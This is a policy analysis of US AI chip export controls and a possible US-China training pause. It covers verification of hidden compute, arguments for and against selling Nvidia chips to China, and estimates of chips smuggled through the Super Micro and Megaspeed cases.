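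The first check is to subtract the chips investigators have found from the number made and sold, which manufacturers know roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten give a public version of this calculation, based on Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have up to roughly a million chips, so this check can't rule out a project with 100,000.

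Governments should be able to count chips more accurately than outside researchers, because they can demand records that those researchers never see. But for smuggled chips, the official sales record may end with a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia. It can show that chips are missing, but not where they went.

The draft also relies on whistleblowers, and offers them and their families protection and asylum. A large data centre needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Anyone who did would still need a safe way to make contact and get out of the country, which a government running a secret project would try to prevent. Satellites and foreign intelligence agencies provide further checks, although Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

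Time could help the inspectors. If the coalition tracks all new chips, a hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors need to find it only once. Its chips will also wear out. But this helps only if the ban on research holds. If a secret project kept improving its algorithms at the historical rate of threefold a year, each chip could do 27 times as much useful training after three years. Even if half the chips had failed by then, the rest could do more than 13 times as much as the full stock could at the start.

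A cheat with fewer chips might use them for banned research and then try to do the large training run in a declared data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this likely and proposes that inspectors examine the training on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. These checks could expose a project too small to work alone, but a project with 100,000 H100e of its own would have much less need to use a declared data centre.

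Supporters of an agreement can fairly reply that all 660,000 H100e are uncounted today, and that even a declaration that hid 100,000 of them would put the other 560,000 under inspection. Whether that would be a good agreement for the United States depends on how much China could do with the hidden 100,000 while American developers were paused.

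## The view that tighter controls fail or make an agreement harder

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would end most chip controls between the United States and China once both countries had joined. Critics want the United States to ease the controls sooner, for different reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that they weaken American influence over Chinese AI and push China to build its own chips. The Chinese government objects that they unfairly suppress its technology industry. Some people who want a pause fear that the controls make China less likely to agree to one.

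### Huang's case for selling chips to China

Huang defended chip sales to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026). He argued that an AI model runs best on the chips its developers tune it for, so people in other countries who adopt a Chinese model tuned for Nvidia's hardware have a reason to buy American chips. If Chinese companies can't get Nvidia chips, he argued, they will tune their models for Huawei's, and foreign users will have a reason to buy those instead. Huang said that the day DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

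He thinks China is already moving away from American hardware. Huawei had just finished a record year, several chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost its large share of the Chinese market. He compared the controls to the policies he believes drove American telecoms companies out of most of the world.

Patel objected that two of Huang's claims conflicted. Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, and that Chinese developers would do the same things without Nvidia. Huang replied that people with no better choice take the only one they have, which makes the claims compatible. Patel also objected that better chips provide more compute, which can train models with stronger hacking abilities. Huang accepted that sales would give China compute ("So what?") and said that one could make the same complaint about memory chips or electricity.

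Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. China provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025).

Selling chips might also preserve some leverage, because a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if Washington stops the sales. This leverage would be limited during a pause, though, because chips keep working for years after delivery. An embargo could stop a secret Chinese project from growing but could not shut it down.

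Legal sales would also make China's stock of chips much larger. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia exports three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these would amount to roughly four and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Inspectors verifying a pause would have more chips to track, but they would start with a record of who had bought the legal ones, so fewer chips would be unknown to them.

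### How far China can supply itself

If Huang is right that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, the effect should eventually appear in Huawei's output. McGuire, who supports the controls, found little sign of it in 2025. The best American AI chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied that the gap would reach 17 times by late 2027. Huawei planned to release new chips in 2026 with less processing power than the Ascend 910C it already sold. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100.

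Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes vary widely. The US Commerce Department put China's total output for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected the company to make 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire took the top of that range as his central case and doubled it for a high case:

| Year | Huawei chips, central case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
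|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

The share falls even as Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and improves them faster.

These forecasts are now a year old. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in a mid-2026 podcast interview that SMIC might double its capacity for advanced chips within about six months (Differentiated Understanding, *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*). SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it pushes older equipment to its limits. More than 90 per cent of its smartphone chips work, but a much smaller share of its AI chips do, which are denser and more complicated.

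Demand for SMIC's capacity is intense. Huawei competes for it with start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads, and with companies such as Alibaba that design chips for their own use. Triolo heard in China that SMIC cut the capacity it had promised one start-up after a large technology company offered more money. This supports Huang's claim that a broad Chinese chip industry is developing under the controls. It does not show that the industry is catching up, since McGuire already forecasts that Huawei's output will at least double every year.

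In a pause, the absolute number of Chinese chips matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's worldwide output, which is a sensible measure for a race. McGuire's central case for 2025 is 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. If each is worth 60 per cent of an H100, they come to about 240,000 H100e. On those figures, Huawei could equip a secret project of 100,000 H100e with about five months' output. China could therefore cheat on a pause without smuggled chips, though the government would have to take scarce chips from Huawei's customers.

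It is unclear how many of these chips China could make entirely by itself. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, for Huawei. Some of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 probably contained these dies. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, held back production. According to Triolo's interview, Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory before the restriction, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT was increasing its own output.

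The controls' role in causing the push for self-reliance is harder to judge. Triolo said that Huawei had spent about ten years building a chip design team before the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and that some of its designs were by then on a par with Nvidia's. The ambition to design advanced chips therefore predates the 2022 controls. But Huawei had relied on TSMC to make its chips, and the restrictions forced it to find a manufacturer at home. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua researcher who criticised Amodei's motives, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that controls both limit China's usual ways of acquiring technology and accelerate its efforts to replace them.

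The case for selling chips also doesn't depend on selling the machines that make them. McGuire attributes SMIC's difficulties largely to controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States could keep those controls and still let Nvidia compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, which would reduce demand for Huawei's chips without helping SMIC improve them.

However, Beijing restricted H20 imports in 2025, which suggests it might not allow Nvidia to compete. McGuire thinks the restriction was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, since Chinese companies were so short of compute. If so, it may have worked, because Trump approved the H200 a few months later. Beijing may instead have accepted a shortage to guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers, in which case American sales cannot keep China dependent for long.

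H200 sales started slowly and later grew, which fits either explanation, though American testing and licensing requirements could also have caused the delay. To make his case, Huang would have to show that Beijing would let Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia chips in large numbers, and that these purchases would slow the expansion of Huawei and SMIC.

### Beijing's objections and threats

The Chinese government presents the controls as an American attempt to dominate AI, but the "technological hegemony" remark that Stan reported was probably not about Amodei's essay. The commerce ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay, when it replied to American accusations of distillation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

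In the statement, the ministry accused the United States of seeking "a monopoly on computing power" and of double standards, since American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It said that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and that China was willing to take part on equal terms. But it also said that China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

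The foreign ministry responded to Amodei on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for all parties to work together and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News. A harsher editorial in the state-backed *Global Times*, quoted by The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

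Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer quoted by People's Daily Online, said it was contradictory for Amodei to call for both restrictions and cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, raised the same problem about safety talks in comments to ABC News. If the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

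On 30 August, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which often signals official thinking, had set out conditions for such talks. The United States would first have to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The participants would then decide together which issues were real security threats and which were only technological competition, as Bloomberg reported in *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Chip controls are the obvious issue that the two governments would classify differently.

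Chinese officials used stronger language as the United States tightened its rules. In June, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it considered loopholes in the chip controls, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In response to the November rules on remote access and exports through Southeast Asia and Brazil, the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rules economic coercion and said they went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific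 countermeasure.

China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced its strictest controls on them yet, covering products with even a trace of Chinese material. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, wrote that the measure strengthened China's position before a meeting between Trump and Xi and increased the risks to American semiconductor supply chains.

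China used export controls again in June 2026, against ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, as Kok (2026) reported in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*. Shanghai Metals Market (2026) judged the move largely symbolic for China's magnet exports in *China Hits Back*. The move shows that Beijing is willing to retaliate with rare earths, but it was a response to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, not to chip controls.

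None of this is strong evidence that controls prevent an agreement. Almost any government would object to restrictions on its industry, whether or not it meant to sign a treaty. China also continued to talk with the United States about AI after nearly four years of controls. Sources told The Straits Times that the two governments planned to discuss frontier AI safety in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the November threat of countermeasures came only days before another meeting between Xi and Trump. The controls may still limit what China would agree to.

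### Would China accept a lower ceiling?

Some supporters of a pause think that the controls make China less likely to accept one. They judge that China will not agree to remain permanently behind the United States in AI, just as the United States would not agree to remain behind China. Chinese leaders have seen their country catch up in many technologies since 1990. According to China's official history, foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward. Chinese leaders would therefore find it very hard to defend a deal that fixed China in second place. The likely outcomes are a continued race or an agreement with the same ceiling for both countries.

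On this view, controls make an equal agreement harder to reach. They make Chinese leaders more suspicious of American intentions, and if they work, they widen the American lead, so the United States has more to give up by accepting equality. Supporters suggest a parallel with the Cold War, when the two superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

If both countries stop training on the same day, the pause is symmetric in its rules but preserves the American lead. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models, so American companies would still have the better ones. An agreement could instead let China train models up to the level of the best American ones, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take the nearest Chinese company about six months. But the United States would then be allowing China to catch up, and would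 have to trust it to stop at that level.

Some opponents also think the controls set a bad precedent. Governments usually reserve an embargo on a basic civilian good, such as oil, for countries they treat as outcasts. If the United States treats China this way in one important area while trading with it normally in others, China has less to lose by behaving like an outcast, for example by attacking a neighbour. Defenders of the controls reply that countries routinely refuse to sell sensitive technology, such as fighter aircraft and satellite parts, to rivals they otherwise trade with. The disagreement is partly about whether AI chips are more like oil or fighter aircraft.

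There is some evidence of distrust among Chinese AI researchers. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies' refusal to stop left him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports that Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. But Liu was complaining about a few companies controlling AI, not about chips, and a researcher's blog post is weak evidence of what Xi would sign.

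### Leverage or provocation

People who work on export controls argue, in reply to pause supporters, that China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. If the United States first gave China equal access to compute, Chinese leaders would have less reason to sign, because they would be in a good position to win. In arms control, countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before it. The controls have also been in place since 2022, so most of the diplomatic damage has already been done. Lifting them now would give up the US advantage without restoring China's trust.

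Opponents of the controls reply that leverage helps bring about a pause only if the government holding it intends to use it for one. The Biden administration did not introduce the controls for that purpose, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. Opponents think the United States has plenty of other leverage over China but that trust is scarce. They also dispute that the damage to trust is permanent. When Trump partly reversed his 2025 tariffs, financial markets partly recovered, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. Over a longer period, the United States and China went from fighting each other in Korea in the early 1950s to permanent normal trade relations in 2000.

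The two sides disagree less about what a final agreement should contain than about what to do beforehand. Even the argument for leverage implies that Washington should lift at least some controls when China signs, since otherwise China would gain little by signing. Both sides could criticize Amodei's plan because it adds to Chinese suspicion without offering relief in return.

Those who defend the controls as useful leverage would need to show that Beijing wants American chips enough to accept inspections for them, and that an American government would make the trade. A public offer to end specified controls in return for a verified halt would test both. China refused the H20, so it might turn such an offer down, but its later H200 purchases suggest that better chips have some appeal.

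Those who consider the controls a provocation would have to show that easing them changes China's behaviour on AI safety. The United States eased them by approving the H200, and by September 2026 the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to an AI dialogue. That is consistent with this view, but the governments were also in dispute over rare earths and military blacklists, so it is hard to attribute the dialogue to the easing. A Chinese concession that Beijing explicitly linked to the easing, such as access for foreign inspectors, would be more persuasive evidence.

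Smuggling reduces the leverage the United States gets from its chip controls, but Beijing still resents them. Chinese developers who can get Nvidia chips on the black market have less need of an agreement that would let them buy the chips legally. Supporters of tighter controls can use this to argue for better enforcement, while opponents can argue that the United States is straining relations with China over controls that don't work. Which argument is stronger depends partly on how many chips are getting through.

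## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips start from criminal cases and news investigations, then allow for undetected smuggling. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in smuggling allegations up to the end of 2025. The first concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, and one defendant has pleaded guilty. The second concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that senators asked Huang about. Nvidia says it has now found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips.

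### Super Micro

Super Micro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely claimed it would use them itself, and sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors do not name the company, but Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that it was OBON, a firm in Bangkok.

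The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, which may be more than what reached China. The indictment gives a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. It also alleges, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them ended up in China. This is plausible because, by Grunewald's figures, the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

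Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100e. If the $510 million worth of servers had the same mix, they contained about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. For its own estimate, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China, or about 70,000 to 141,000 H100e.

Prosecutors also allege that the group placed thousands of non-working replica servers in a warehouse to satisfy Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and later a Commerce Department inspector. If this is true, auditors and inspectors cannot reliably count chips by counting the servers in a warehouse.

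Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

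Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company has also disclosed a grand jury subpoena covering the indictment and its compliance programme.

Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that some servers went to China, but it does not establish how many, and the allegations against Liaw remain unproven. A trial could bring out shipping records that would narrow the range of estimates.

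### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Renting out chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies was generally legal, so the size of its purchases is not in itself evidence of smuggling. Suspicion grew after Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found only about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

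Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips were B200s, which makes the missing chips equivalent in computing power to about 111,000 H100s. They would add almost as much to China's compute as all the Super Micro purchases, with far fewer chips.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". But according to Grunewald, Nvidia has not said how many it found in the additional warehouses. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald also cites *The Information*, whose sources said that Megaspeed either rented its chips out remotely or physically shipped them into China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings,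 according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

If Nvidia's later count is right, Megaspeed may have smuggled few chips or none. But "substantially all" could still leave some chips missing, and 5 per cent of 136,000 would be 6,800. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the result, so the count would be much more convincing if the company published the number at each site and an outside inspector checked the serial numbers. The Super Micro indictment shows why the inspector should also turn the servers on to check that they work.

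### What Huang told Congress

Huang gave evidence twice in the first week of December 2026. In a prepared statement for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath during the 11-hour interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The admission Meeks described was about Nvidia chips in general, not Megaspeed specifically.

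The admission was a considerable change. Huang had once said he was certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Two days after the House interview, in a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he acknowledged that recent media reports had raised additional questions about Megaspeed and said that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also wrote that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

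His evidence did little to improve the count. The House committee's Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling. Nvidia should have the answers in its files. Gioino reports that Commerce Department investigators asked the company for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia blocked further sales. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, said in his opening remarks that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

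### Other cases

Epoch AI's database of alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025 contains ten other cases, which together are much smaller than either the Super Micro case or the Megaspeed case.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment; one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | News reports of Nvidia's audit; no public charges |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Accusation against its chief executive, who pleaded not guilty |
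| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Eight others | 17,000 | 17,000 | Indictments and news investigations |
| Epoch AI's total, rounded | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Aperia, a Singapore company, was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. One much smaller case involves a college student and six chips. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, which is sensible because a conspiracy charge doesn't mean that any chips arrived. In a March 2026 case, for example, the defendants allegedly "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

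More allegations have appeared since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In the largest, a Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through a network of Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The allegation comes from reporting by *The Information*, cited by Grunewald, that relies on two people who know the executive. If the chips were the same mix as in the Super Micro case, they would amount to about 420,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's whole list.

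The 240,000 chips cannot simply be added to that list, because an unknown number may have been among Megaspeed's own purchases and others might have passed through Super Micro's alleged customer. But Megaspeed is known to have imported 136,000 chips in all, and Nvidia found at least 86,000 of those outside China, which leaves at most 50,000. If the report is accurate, most of the 240,000 must have come from sources other than Megaspeed.

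In autumn 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 per chip, the servers would have held nearly 10,000 chips. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of the B300, a newer chip than the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

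Evidence about who uses the chips is rarer. According to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The filings list a drone distributor as the servers' owner and a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer as the seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are correct, at least one leading Chinese developer uses smuggled chips, supplied through companies that few investigators would think to check.

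### From known cases to a total

Known cases give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the amount of smuggling. Some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, but other smugglers have presumably escaped notice. Epoch AI adjusts for both problems. Its calculation for diversion, in simplified form, is:

total smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

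The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that appears in public cases. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of it, the real total is four times what they have found.

Epoch AI starts with the 282,000 H100e in its database and discounts each case according to the evidence. It counts at least half of the Super Micro purchases because they appear in an indictment, but for Megaspeed it allows for the possibility that no chips were smuggled. It then discounts the total for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80 per cent, and divides the result by a detection rate with a median of about 25 per cent. Because these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all of them to produce a range of results. The median result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

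This calculation depends more on the detection rate than on anything else, so the table below shows the totals that different rates would imply. One column includes every allegation at face value. The other uses about 130,000 H100e, roughly what must remain after Epoch AI's discounts if a 25 per cent detection rate gives its median estimate of 530,000.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if about 130,000 H100e did |
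|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

Lowering the assumed share from 80 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the estimated total by eight, even with no new evidence about shipments. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

Epoch AI bases its median on other kinds of crime. It cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also leaves a trail of company accounts. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often use this trail to discover earlier shipments. These are reasonable arguments for a detection rate well above that for drugs, but nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

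If about 130,000 H100e of the known cases are real and the total is 530,000, another 400,000 went undetected. That is nearly three more schemes as large as the entire Super Micro case, or a great many small ones. The network of 240,000 chips reported in November 2026, perhaps 420,000 H100e, is about the right size to account for the undetected chips by itself. Before that report, it was reasonable to doubt that so much smuggling could stay hidden. If investigators confirm the network, it would support Epoch AI's assumption that most smuggling was still undetected in April. It would not necessarily raise the total, because the estimate already includes an allowance for cases like this.

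The calculation also magnifies errors in the known cases. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, every 10,000 H100e wrongly counted as smuggled adds 40,000 to the estimate. Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the alleged compute, so the estimate would fall noticeably if all of its chips were confirmed to be in Southeast Asia. It would fall by less than two-fifths, because Epoch AI has already discounted the case heavily.

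### The market inside China

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate based on how many chips Chinese dealers sell. The dealers trade openly, so reporters can visit and interview them. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. *The New York Times* found a similar number shortly afterwards. One dealer told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

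Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, following a method that Grunewald and Tim Fist developed at CNAS. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor per year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade and scales up the result to include the rest.

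A rough version of the sum for 2024 takes a middle value from each range, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips:

75 vendors × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

Epoch AI's full simulation allows for a few dealers who sell far more than the others, which raises the total. It also allows for vendors selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year from April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20 and demand on the black market rose. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

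The median estimate for both years together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because reporters can count shops far more easily than sales. Vendors may exaggerate their business to attract customers, or several may advertise the same stock. A few very large dealers could also sell more than all the others combined and never speak to a journalist.

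The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. That pace would bring in about 176,000 H100e a year, far below Epoch AI's central estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, or the newspaper may have seen only part of the market. The Super Micro indictment supports the second explanation, because it alleges that a single scheme sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks of the same period.

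### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the diversion and resale calculations both estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific amounts. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

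The combined figure is close to the resale estimate of 700,000, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a typical draw from one with a very high draw from the other still gives a high number, and this happens often enough to raise the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a high draw from one distribution is often paired with a low draw from the other.

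The narrower interval probably understates the uncertainty a little. Averaging works best when two estimates have unrelated errors, but these two share some evidence. Epoch AI acknowledges that the chips for sale in the *Financial Times* investigation may have included chips from the Super Micro case. The newspaper found that Super Micro's servers were popular on the Chinese black market.

Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production had provided China with about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of the country's total at the bottom of the interval, a third at the median and well over half at the top. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute, and roughly equal to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

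### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two other estimates. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for CNAS covers 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
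| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is about 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing power is 47 per cent higher, so much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent, with a larger share of old A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between H100s or H200s and the newer Blackwells, which is more Blackwells than ChinaTalk assumed. The allegations in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases support Epoch AI's view.

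The broad agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or their sales, the other two estimates probably contain part of the same error. The calculation from diversion cases is the most independent check, but it depends on an assumed detection rate.

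Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This share is larger than any of these estimates, but it covers a broader category. It is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of one third, which excludes remote access. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Chinese companies would have to rent about 400,000 to 500,000 H100e abroad to bring the combined share to almost half.

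Grunewald also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licences that the United States began to allow in December 2025. That is fewer than the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not at first find. His figure may be too low, because Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a single quarter, which would buy about 70,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 each that Megaspeed paid. Some of those chips might not have been delivered when he wrote. Either way, licensed sales have been much smaller than the estimates of smuggling.

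### What trade statistics can show

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has used trade data to argue for a much larger total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled AI capacity. A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the comparison with other estimates requires a conversion. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included:

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per H100 ≈ 1.07 million H100s

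Newer chips do more calculations for the same power, so 1.5 gigawatts of chips would equal more H100e if many of them were Blackwells. Grunewald puts the servers in the Super Micro case at over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be at most 2.1 million H100e. The claim therefore corresponds to between 1.1 and 2.1 million H100e, which is at the high end of Epoch AI's interval or above it. Any chips smuggled in 2026 would account for part of the difference, since Epoch AI's estimate only covers the period through December 2025.

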